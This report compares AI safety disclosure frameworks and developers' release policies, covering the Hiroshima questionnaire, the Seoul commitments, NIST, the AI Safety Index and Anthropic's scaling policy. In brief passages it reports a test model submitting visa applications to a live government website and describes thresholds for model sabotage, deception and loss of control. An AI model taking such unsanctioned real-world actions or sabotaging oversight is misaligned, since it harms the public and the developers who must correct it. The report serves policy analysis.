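| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | Public, with sensitive details only for trusted parties such as its own government | No penalty, but graders such as the Future of Life Institute may mark it down |
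| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US) | Choose from lists of suggested actions | Nobody outside, unless the company decides otherwise | Nothing |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (China) | Apply countermeasures to a list of risks | Nobody outside, under the framework itself | Nothing under the framework, though separate binding rules cover public chatbots |

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its 2023 summit in Japan. The process led to a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has run a questionnaire on how organizations apply the code. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the questionnaire takes three to four hours to complete.

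The original form, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections:

| Section | Questions | One thing it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | Testing before a model leaves development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | Protection of unreleased model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Sources of training data |
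| Governance and incident management | 8 | Public reporting of incidents |
| Content authentication | 2 | Watermarks on AI-generated material |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | Work to reduce environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Support for digital literacy |

The last section is for examples of good works, so companies can use it to advertise. The other sections cover much of what a buyer or researcher would want to know, but nearly all the questions are open-ended and none sets a minimum for an acceptable answer.

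The OECD publishes each report in full without reviewing or verifying it, and tells organizations to leave out anything confidential. Nobody receives a fuller version, whereas the EU's AI Office can get the material that developers withhold from the public.

### Who has answered

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, Cohere joined in 2026, and Amazon and AI21 Labs reported only in 2025. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) counts Google among the first respondents. Google is probably also the American organization whose name is missing from the 2026 list.

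There are no reports from Meta, xAI, Mistral or IBM. IBM came first in the Transparency Index, so a missing report isn't proof of secrecy. Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing, probably because they weren't eligible. The original rules required respondents to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that had adopted the OECD's AI principles, and China met none of these conditions.

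Most respondents don't build foundation models. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea. The total number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how open the leading developers are.

When the OECD launched version 2.0 of the form in May 2026, OECD (2026) listed 55 organizations that had promised to complete it. About 20 of them had a report online six months later. Amazon and Mistral did not, but they may still submit one, because the OECD's next analysis will include reports submitted by 15 January 2027. The form takes an afternoon to fill in, though getting a company's lawyers to approve the answers almost certainly takes longer.

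### What the answers contain

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyzed the first 20 reports. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, most organizations tell users when they are dealing with AI, but few have adopted technical tools such as watermarks. Organizations that develop highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts, which the public can't read.

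A later review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), was more critical. It drew on 24 reports, a survey of 110 people and interviews with others who had designed or used the form. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Comparing two reports may therefore mean comparing a corporate policy with a test of one product.

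Companies described their testing programs but rarely included error rates or benchmark scores that would show whether the programs worked. Most also failed to separate current practices from planned ones. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which ask whether an organization does something without asking how. But they found that some foundation model developers, which have the staff to answer in detail, used the form mainly to point to their own documents.

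### Two answers to one question

The third question in the first section asks how an organization tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development. The table compares the answers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports, both titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* and published by the OECD in April 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One sentence | Five paragraphs |
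| Method | Refers to a section of its Transparency Hub, a part of its website | Attacks on the model by people and by automated tools |
| Outside testers | Not in the answer | A network of experts, the US and UK government institutes, METR and Apollo Research |
| Example | None | More than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o before its launch |
| Result that would hold a model back | Not in the answer | Not in this answer, though an earlier one describes two risk levels that require safeguards |

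OpenAI's answer is clearly more useful to readers of the form. But it doesn't include what the testers found, and its main example was a model released almost a year earlier.

The companies chose to fill in the form differently, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic tests or discloses less. Its report links to a full system card, and later that year it scored 11 points higher than OpenAI in the Transparency Index. Linking avoids writing the same thing twice, but a web page can change, so a reader in 2026 can't be sure what the linked page contained when Anthropic submitted its answer.

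The next question on the form, and the only one with a yes-or-no answer, is whether the organization uses incident reports to help identify risks. Both companies answered yes. Readers can compare these answers directly but learn almost nothing from them.

Version 2.0 is meant to fix this by combining tick boxes with written descriptions. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that readers can now see how many organizations report a practice and how they carry it out. The new form also covers AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organizations that responded between June and September build or use agents. Twenty of them described specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system around an agent, including its tools, its memory and the other software it can reach.

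These numbers are an improvement because they show which practices are uncommon across the group, but they still rely on what each company reports about itself.

### The promise made in Seoul

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework rather than answer a set of questions. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, and four more joined later. The framework was due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and had to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. Signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

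By late 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework that SaferAI could score in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

| Published a framework (12) | No framework among those scored (8) |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai |

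Twelve is a respectable number given that breaking the promise carries no penalty, and it includes the best-known American developers. But the number does not measure the quality of the documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the newer frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear authority over decisions.

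No official body checks whether signatories keep their promises, so that job has fallen to nonprofits.

### NIST's list of actions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under these, a company should assign responsibility, work out where a system could cause harm, test for that harm and act on the results. The framework covers all kinds of AI, so in July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. The risks include help with weapons, false statements, leaks of private data and energy use.

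Neither document asks a company to publish a report or send one to NIST. Both describe how to manage risk and let each company choose the actions that suit its situation, so two companies could follow NIST and have few practices in common. OpenAI, for example, told the OECD that its company-wide risk framework is "aligned with ISO 27001 and NIST" (ISO 27001 is an information security standard). It didn't list the actions it had adopted, so readers can't check the claim.

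NIST's guidance has since begun to deal more directly with the problems of the largest developers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the US government's response after Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website. A White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defense official in charge of designing a process. The day after the task force's first formal meeting, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

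### China's framework and the filing behind it

TC260, a national standards committee, published China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. Like the NIST profile, it is a catalog. It separates risks in the technology itself, such as biased data or unreliable output, from risks in how people use it, and matches both with technical and organizational measures. The second version has more on loss of human control and on open models. The framework doesn't require developers to publish anything about a particular model.

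In China, model-level reporting comes from a binding rule rather than a voluntary framework. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a safety assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. TC260's 2024 technical requirements for the assessment list 31 risks and call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When testers put 1,000 of these to the model, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

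The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes the names of services that have completed the filing, but not their assessments. The public can see that DeepSeek's chatbot passed, but not how well it did. The listed risks also include content that the state considers politically harmful, so passing is only partly a sign of safety in the sense used in the Transparency Index or the AI Safety Index.

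### Practice for the law, or a choice of what to show?

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that it prepares companies for binding rules. According to the OECD, some of the first Hiroshima respondents told researchers that they treated reporting as preparation for regulation. Several also found that it clarified how responsibilities were divided among their engineers, lawyers and executives. Companies could plausibly gain that clarity even if no outsider read their reports.

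The content also overlaps with EU rules. OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that the French nonprofit CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions touch on something the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, align strongly or partly.

But the same article recommends that companies reuse their EU compliance files to answer the questionnaire, which means that complying with the law prepares them for the voluntary report. Hersey found a hint of this in the 2025 answers, where companies stressed that EU legislation informed their approach. The Seoul commitments are a better example of voluntary work preparing companies for the law. Companies that had written a safety framework under those commitments had a draft to work from when California made one compulsory.

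More evidence supports the opposing view, that voluntary reporting lets companies choose what to show. Companies decide whether to answer, whether to describe a model or a policy, and whether to give figures. Fewer than half of the 17 organizations on the task force that helped develop the Hiroshima form submitted a report in the first round, according to Bogen and colleagues. Respondents also strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage others from taking part. OpenAI's candor about late outside testing did draw criticism in the AI Safety Index, which supports their concern. But without some comparison, a company gains little from answering carefully and can appear on the same list by submitting a page of links.

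## How do the frameworks compare, item by item?

Five frameworks cover most of what leading developers are asked to disclose: the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the AI Safety Index, the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the Hiroshima questionnaire. All five cover risk tests, risk thresholds, mitigations, external evaluation and incidents. They differ much more in who can read the answers than in the topics they cover. None includes routine checks of whether the answers are true.

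### Ten items in five frameworks

In the table, "public" means the framework requires or rewards information anyone can read. "Private" means the information goes only to a regulator or to downstream developers. "Not asked" means the framework doesn't call for the disclosure. The Hiroshima column follows the original 2025 form.

| Item | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | Hiroshima questionnaire |
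|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public | Not asked | Private | Not asked | Public |
| Compute and energy | Public | Not asked | Private | Not asked | Not asked |
| Capability tests | Public | Not asked | Private, if relevant to systemic risk | Not asked | Public, methods only |
| Risk tests | Public | Public | Private | Public summary; private for internal use | Public, methods only |
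| Risk thresholds | Public | Public | Private | Public | Public, in general terms |
| Mitigations and their efficacy | Public | Public | Private | Public | Public |
| External evaluation | Public | Public | Private | Public, extent only | Public |
| Incidents | Public | Public | Private | Private, with an anonymous annual summary | Public, procedures only |
| Usage and impact | Public | Public, military use only | Private | Not asked | Public, mainly benefits |
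| Whistleblower protection | Public | Public | Not asked, though encouraged | Not asked, but protection is compulsory | Not asked |

In this comparison, capability tests measure ordinary skills such as coding, while tests for dangerous skills such as hacking count as risk tests. SB 53 requires developers to state a model's intended uses, but not to disclose how people actually use it.

The Code's column has no "public" cells because the Code requires public summaries only in some cases. The AI Act itself requires the public summary of training content.

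The number of "public" cells is a misleading way to compare the frameworks. The Hiroshima questionnaire has eight and SB 53 has four, but the Hiroshima answers are weaker evidence because a company can answer the OECD with a link, or not at all. In California, a large developer that fails to publish a required document risks a penalty of up to $1 million.

### The five items in every framework

The frameworks may cover the same item in very different depth. Take a biology test that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.5. The Future of Life Institute records that it has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, and that OpenAI compared the model with 12 people who had PhDs. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. For a test like this, the frameworks call for:

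- Transparency Index: measured results, published when the model comes out. A second point requires open-source code and prompts for all the developer's risk tests.
- AI Safety Index: nothing fixed. Reviewers consider whether the developer ran such tests and how it drew out the model's full ability, and then give one grade for the whole domain.
- Code of Practice: full results for the AI Office, including how the developer ran and scored the test, how people did, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs.
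- SB 53: a public summary, which might be two sentences long.
- Hiroshima questionnaire: a description of how the company tests its models, with no need for a score.

The Code also requires developers to use testing methods that are at least state of the art. Their results must have internal validity (the test measures what it claims to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same result). The other four frameworks have no comparable standard for testing, although the Transparency Index rewards reproducibility.

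Alongside its own indicators, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the relevant parts of the Code and the three US state laws. It told them to treat these provisions as context and apply their own judgment. A company can therefore comply with every law on dangerous capability tests and still get a poor grade for its testing.

The five frameworks also cover mitigations unevenly. Only the Transparency Index calls for public test results from before and after a developer applied its safeguards. These results are the most useful evidence for a reader, because a list of safeguards doesn't show that they work.

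The frameworks overlap least on incidents. SB 53 covers only a narrow set of them and keeps individual reports confidential, while the Hiroshima form focuses on procedures. The AI Safety Index has an indicator for publicly reported harms and how the company responded. Its evidence includes lawsuits and press reports, so a company can be scrutinized even if it doesn't disclose an incident itself.

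A developer could meet most of the other four frameworks' requests for information about risk tests, mitigations and external evaluation by publishing its EU model report with the dangerous details removed.

### What only one framework covers

Only the Transparency Index asks developers to publish their computing and energy figures. It is also the only one of the five that covers what the model cost to build, how much water its training used, how the developer's data workers are paid, and which government contracts are the largest. The Code covers computing and energy, but developers give those figures to authorities only on request. SB 53 doesn't require them, even though its threshold depends on computing power.

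The AI Safety Index is the only one of these frameworks that covers military work, lobbying and plans for controlling AI that surpasses people. Its use of press investigations is an advantage because companies rarely volunteer much about their military work or lobbying.

Each of the other three frameworks also has an item that the others lack. The Code requires developers to forecast when they will have a model in a higher risk tier. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models. The Hiroshima form lets companies describe how they support digital literacy, which is the least useful of the three items for judging a model.

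Training data may soon become less of an exception. Wan and colleagues matched the index's data questions to the EU's template for the public summary, and they expect the summaries to raise scores from the 2026 edition onward. But the match isn't independent evidence that these are the right questions, since Rishi Bommasani helped lead the index and write the Code.

### Disclosure or conduct?

Suppose a developer publishes one sentence: "No outsider tested this model before we released it." The five frameworks would treat this admission differently.

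The frameworks would treat a developer's statement that it used no external evaluators differently. In the Transparency Index, the statement could earn a point, because developers can get credit for disclosing that they don't follow a practice. In the AI Safety Index, it would probably lower the developer's grade for risk assessment. A developer following the Code would have to justify the lack of external evaluators to the AI Office. In California, the statement might well satisfy the duty to summarize how far outsiders were involved. The OECD would publish the statement as written.

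A company can have a good whistleblower policy and still treat whistleblowers poorly. The Transparency Index gives one point for disclosing a policy. The AI Safety Index has separate indicators for whether the public can read the policy, how good it is, and what has happened to people who spoke up. According to the Future of Life Institute, only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblower policy by June 2026. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies.

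A company with such a record could still rightly earn the Transparency Index's point, because the point depends on whether the public can find the policy. An employee would be wrong to take the point as a sign that it is safe to speak up.

SB 53 takes a third approach and regulates the conduct directly, but it doesn't require developers to tell the public how many people use their internal reporting channels or what happens to those who do. The Code is less strict, and treats reminding staff of a whistleblower policy every year as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk.

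The difference affects what a company gains by being honest. An index that rewards disclosure doesn't penalize a company for admitting a weakness, but it doesn't reward fixing the weakness either. When reviewers grade conduct, a company has a reason to improve but also to hide its failures. A law can address both problems by penalizing developers that conceal required information or break their promises, as SB 53 does for safety frameworks.

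Grades in the AI Safety Index depend on disclosure as well as conduct. One of its six domains gives credit for sharing information, and missing evidence can lower a grade in the other five.

### Which framework checks whether a disclosure is true?

The EU's system comes closest to verifying developers' reports, because the AI Office can test a model itself and compare the results with what the developer reported. But the Code doesn't guarantee that the Office will do this for any particular report.

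California's penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk should discourage outright lies, but the state has no comparable power to test a model.

The other three frameworks have no legal powers. The Transparency Index's scorers check whether an answer meets the rule for a point, but they can't inspect a company's training data to see whether the answer is correct. The OECD doesn't verify Hiroshima reports. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved".

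The AI Safety Index does have some evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' word. In its domain on current harms, reviewers see results from four outside sources of tests:

- HELM Safety;
- AIR-Bench, another Stanford benchmark, which draws its risk categories from government regulations and company policies;
- TrustLLM, which covers safety, ethics and other aspects of trustworthiness;
- a set of safety benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

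These tests can contradict a company's claims that its safeguards are strong, but they can't confirm that the company followed its safety framework or reported its internal tests correctly.

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, readers of all five frameworks mostly have to trust the developer.

### Two comparisons from 2024

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* compared frameworks before most of these rules existed. It counted how many of the Transparency Index's original 100 indicators matched a requirement in each of six government policies. It used the policies as they stood on 1 February 2024, when the EU had negotiated the AI Act but not yet published it.

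| Policy | Matching indicators (of 100) | Who would receive the information |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 30 | Public, companies and government |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (a bill) | 20 | Public |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | 12 | Public |
| Canada's voluntary code | 9 | Public and companies |
| White House voluntary commitments | 7 | Public |
| US executive order on AI | 5 | Government |

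Of the 100 indicators, 43 matched at least one policy and 57 matched none. The paper reports an average of 10 matches per policy, but its totals add up to 83, which makes the average about 14.

As in the newer frameworks, governments asked for more information about what a model might do than about how the company made it. Five of the six policies called for descriptions of a model's limitations and mitigations, and five called for tests of intentional harm, such as disinformation. Three called for no information about the data, labor or computing power behind a model, and none called for information about the workers who prepare the data.

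The figure of 30 for the AI Act includes information that goes only to authorities or business customers, so it doesn't mean that the public learns 30 things about each model. It also doesn't apply to the current index, which keeps only nine of the original indicators unchanged.

A match could also be loose. The researchers complained that the policies rarely stated how precise a number had to be or what a broad term such as "risk" covered. They cited social media as an example of what precise rules can achieve. In the first round of reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, X disclosed that it had more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English, but no more than two for each of several other languages, including Bulgarian and Hebrew. X might never have disclosed those numbers in response to a general request to describe its moderation.

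A published test result can be misleading if it leaves out how the test was run. The paper gives the example of Google comparing its Gemini model with GPT-4 on a well-known knowledge test. Gemini received 32 worked examples and a prompt to reason step by step, while GPT-4 received five examples and no such prompt. A framework that requires only the score would not reveal this difference.

The second comparison, Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (2024), covered the documentation rules in eight frameworks, including the AI Act, the Hiroshima code of conduct, the Seoul commitments and NIST's risk framework. The documents they mentioned most often were technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets, and incident reports, but most gave little detail on what any of these should contain.

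Partnership on AI recommended that governments agree on which models to regulate and that standards bodies agree on what the documents should contain. The EU's Code has since supplied much of the missing detail for Europe. Governments have made less progress on agreeing which models to regulate. In 2024, the US executive order's threshold for most models was ten times the EU's. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California then adopted the same threshold, so the gap remains.

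### Do the two indices rank companies alike?

Eight companies appear in both the 2025 Transparency Index and the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, so their rankings can be compared. If transparent companies also tend to behave responsibly, the two indices should rank these eight in a similar order.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is:

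ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The table uses the totals from Wan and colleagues and from the Future of Life Institute, and ranks each company only against the other seven.

| Company | Transparency Index | Rank | AI Safety Index | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
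| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum | | | | | | 18 |

The result is:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 108/504 = 0.79

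The two indices agree fairly strongly. Anthropic comes first in both, and Google and OpenAI take the next two places. One passage in the Transparency Index paper gives slightly lower totals for Anthropic and Meta, but these would not change their ranks.

#### Why DeepSeek is so different

DeepSeek ranks fourth for transparency and seventh for safety, which accounts for half of the total disagreement between the two rankings. The correlation among the other seven companies is 0.93.

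DeepSeek earned much of its transparency score by explaining how it built its R1 model. It disclosed how long the final training run took, what hardware it used and how it divided computing power among its teams. It also got three of the four points for basic information about the model. It scored 18 points more than xAI, and at least 11 of those points came from items on data, computing, model information and model access, none of which the AI Safety Index covers.

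DeepSeek disclosed a fair amount about how it trained its model but very little about the model's dangers, and researchers could not tell whether it had checked that the model was safe to release. It earned one of five points each for risks and mitigations. The Future of Life Institute looked at the newer V4 model for its AI Safety Index and found no mention of tests for biological, chemical or hacking risks. DeepSeek had not published a safety framework either.

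The two indices cover different subjects, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. If the Transparency Index had counted only the ten points for risks and mitigations, DeepSeek would still have come fourth of the eight, with two points. Meta and Mistral had one each, and Alibaba and xAI had none. Timing also matters, because by June 2026 Meta and xAI had published risk tests for their newer models.

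#### Why the correlation is weak evidence

Eight companies are too few for a precise estimate, and they aren't a random sample, since both teams deliberately chose prominent ones. Even if the sample were random, a standard approximation would put the true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96.

The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. DeepSeek is one point ahead of Meta in the Transparency Index. If it had scored two points lower, it would have dropped to fifth and the correlation would have risen to 0.86. A two-point difference is well within reasonable disagreement, since the index's two scorers initially disagreed on an average of more than ten indicators per company.

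The Transparency Index assessed each company's main model as of May 2025, while the AI Safety Index used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Between those dates, all eight companies released new models. OpenAI, for example, went from o3 to GPT-5.5, and Meta went from Llama 4 to Muse Spark.

The winter edition of the AI Safety Index came out in December 2025, the same month as the Transparency Index, so its timing is a better match. It didn't include Mistral, but for the other seven companies the correlation between the two indexes was about 0.7. The largest disagreement was over xAI, which ranked fourth for safety but last for transparency. DeepSeek's position as the main exception may therefore be temporary.

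The scores also agree partly because both teams rely heavily on what companies publish. A company that publishes almost nothing will do badly in both, so we should expect a high correlation even if transparency had no effect on how carefully companies behave.

Finally, the eight companies don't include the three most transparent ones, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, because the AI Safety Index doesn't grade them. If it had graded IBM and placed it fifth of nine, between Meta and Alibaba, the correlation would have fallen to 0.67.

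IBM also widens the gap in another comparison between frameworks. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed at least part of the EU's Code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that hadn't. Without IBM, the gap would be about four points. They also point out that the Code was too new to have caused the gap.

### Why IBM's 95 is weak evidence about extreme risk

IBM's record score includes all five points for risks and four of the five for mitigations, but the results it published don't show that its model is especially safe, or even that IBM tested it thoroughly for the worst dangers.

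Wan and colleagues quote IBM's scores for seven kinds of harm, on a scale where higher is better:

- explicit content, 0.85;
- deception, 0.87;
- discrimination, 0.85;
- harmful information, 0.86;
- violence, 0.86;
- substance abuse, 0.84;
- leaks of personal data, 0.81.

The seven scores cover risks that matter to businesses using the model, such as a bank's chatbot insulting customers or revealing their details. But none of them measures how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or how capable it is of escaping human control. "Harmful information" might include some requests about weapons, but an average over many kinds of request would hide how the model handled the weapons requests.

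IBM followed the index's rules. A developer earns a point by publishing results for most of the risks on its own list, so a company that lists only a few everyday harms can score as well on that item as one that tests for catastrophes. IBM also earned the point for disclosing its risk thresholds, which a developer with very lenient thresholds could earn too.

The model may well pose little extreme risk. It was cheap to build by the standards of the leading developers, and a less capable model is usually less useful to an attacker. That would be a good reason not to run expensive tests for weapons or loss of control, but the index gives no points for low risk that comes from limited abilities.

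The total score isn't enough to judge how much a company discloses about risks, because so few of the items cover them. If IBM had earned none of its nine points for risks and mitigations, it would still have scored 86, which is 14 points more than any other company.

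## Do assessments affect whether and how a model is released?

Company safety frameworks are tied most directly to releases, because developers write them to link test results to release decisions. But in the best-documented cases of 2026, Anthropic and the US government restricted models for reasons that no published threshold covered. Some of the evidence came from private tests, and the government's two interventions depended largely on officials who didn't publish their criteria.

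### From a test result to a decision

In principle, a developer following a framework tests a model for a dangerous ability, compares the result with a threshold, and does what the framework prescribes if the model is above it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. For each, it separates Anthropic's own plans from what the company thinks every leading developer should be able to show.

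| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| The model can replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the likeliest threats | The same argument, but covering well-funded groups too |
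| People rely on the model heavily, and it has enough access and skill at deception for serious sabotage | Describe its abilities, tendencies and monitoring in regular risk reports | A strong argument that it won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| The model automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Log all important development work, run ambitious security projects, and get an outside review of the risk reports | Strong arguments about attacks by states, abuse by the company's own staff, and dangerous goals in the model |

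In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger filters and security because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of the first threshold.

The fourth is the hardest to define. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and how efficiently they use it each year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

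In July, Anthropic clarified that a model wouldn't meet this threshold just by keeping progress at its old pace. Suppose AI held the yearly gain at ninefold when it would otherwise have slipped to threefold. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold would not be met, because Anthropic wants to use it to detect the start of self-reinforcing AI progress. That is a reasonable aim, but staff have to estimate how much of any speed-up is due to AI, which they can't measure directly.

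The first step, from test to threshold, is the weakest. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the evidence is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. They need approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model has passed the fourth threshold and the public report is too redacted for outsiders to judge. So for most releases, the people who decide whether to delay a model are also responsible for the company's revenue.

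OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model with a "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" capability needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a test in which the model attacked the browsers Chromium and Firefox. It found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI concluded that it was below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company added that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used".

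Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its September 2025 framework pairs them with earlier alert thresholds to give staff time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a written argument that the model is safe enough before launching it publicly.

### How the promise to pause weakened

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

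That policy was also specific enough for Anthropic to notice when it had broken it. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). It responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, and by replacing tests named in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed work and that fixed tests soon went out of date. Both reasons are plausible, but it is much harder to fail a requirement to make a general argument than to fail a named test with a date.

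On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and gave up the unconditional promise.

Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. It says that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

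The current policy still promises a delay in two situations, both of which involve a model that passes the fourth threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

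Neither promise applies in the case that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which one competitor is careless. The company says it would strongly consider pausing then, but it wouldn't have to.

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly acknowledges the change. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might not adopt its own safeguards unless other developers adopted similar ones.

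The argument about competitors has some merit, since a pause by Anthropic alone might achieve little if OpenAI released an equally dangerous model a month later. But the original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what anyone else did. If each company makes its caution depend on the others, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The change also weakens the laws that make developers follow their published frameworks, because those laws no longer require a company to keep a promise it has withdrawn.

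### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic nevertheless restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026, weeks after weakening its pledge. Only selected organizations received access, and they were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the aim of this program, Project Glasswing, as reducing the risks of broad access.

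Test results clearly influenced the decision, since Anthropic justified it by the model's large increase in hacking ability. The written policy probably didn't require it, because none of the four thresholds concerns hacking and the policy's changelog shows no hacking threshold being removed between April and July. But five days before the announcement, Anthropic had clarified in the policy that it may hold back a model even when no rule requires it to.

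Skeptics suspected that Mythos' cyber capabilities were exaggerated, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several hacking tests and the release of GPT-5.5 hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and building an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw.

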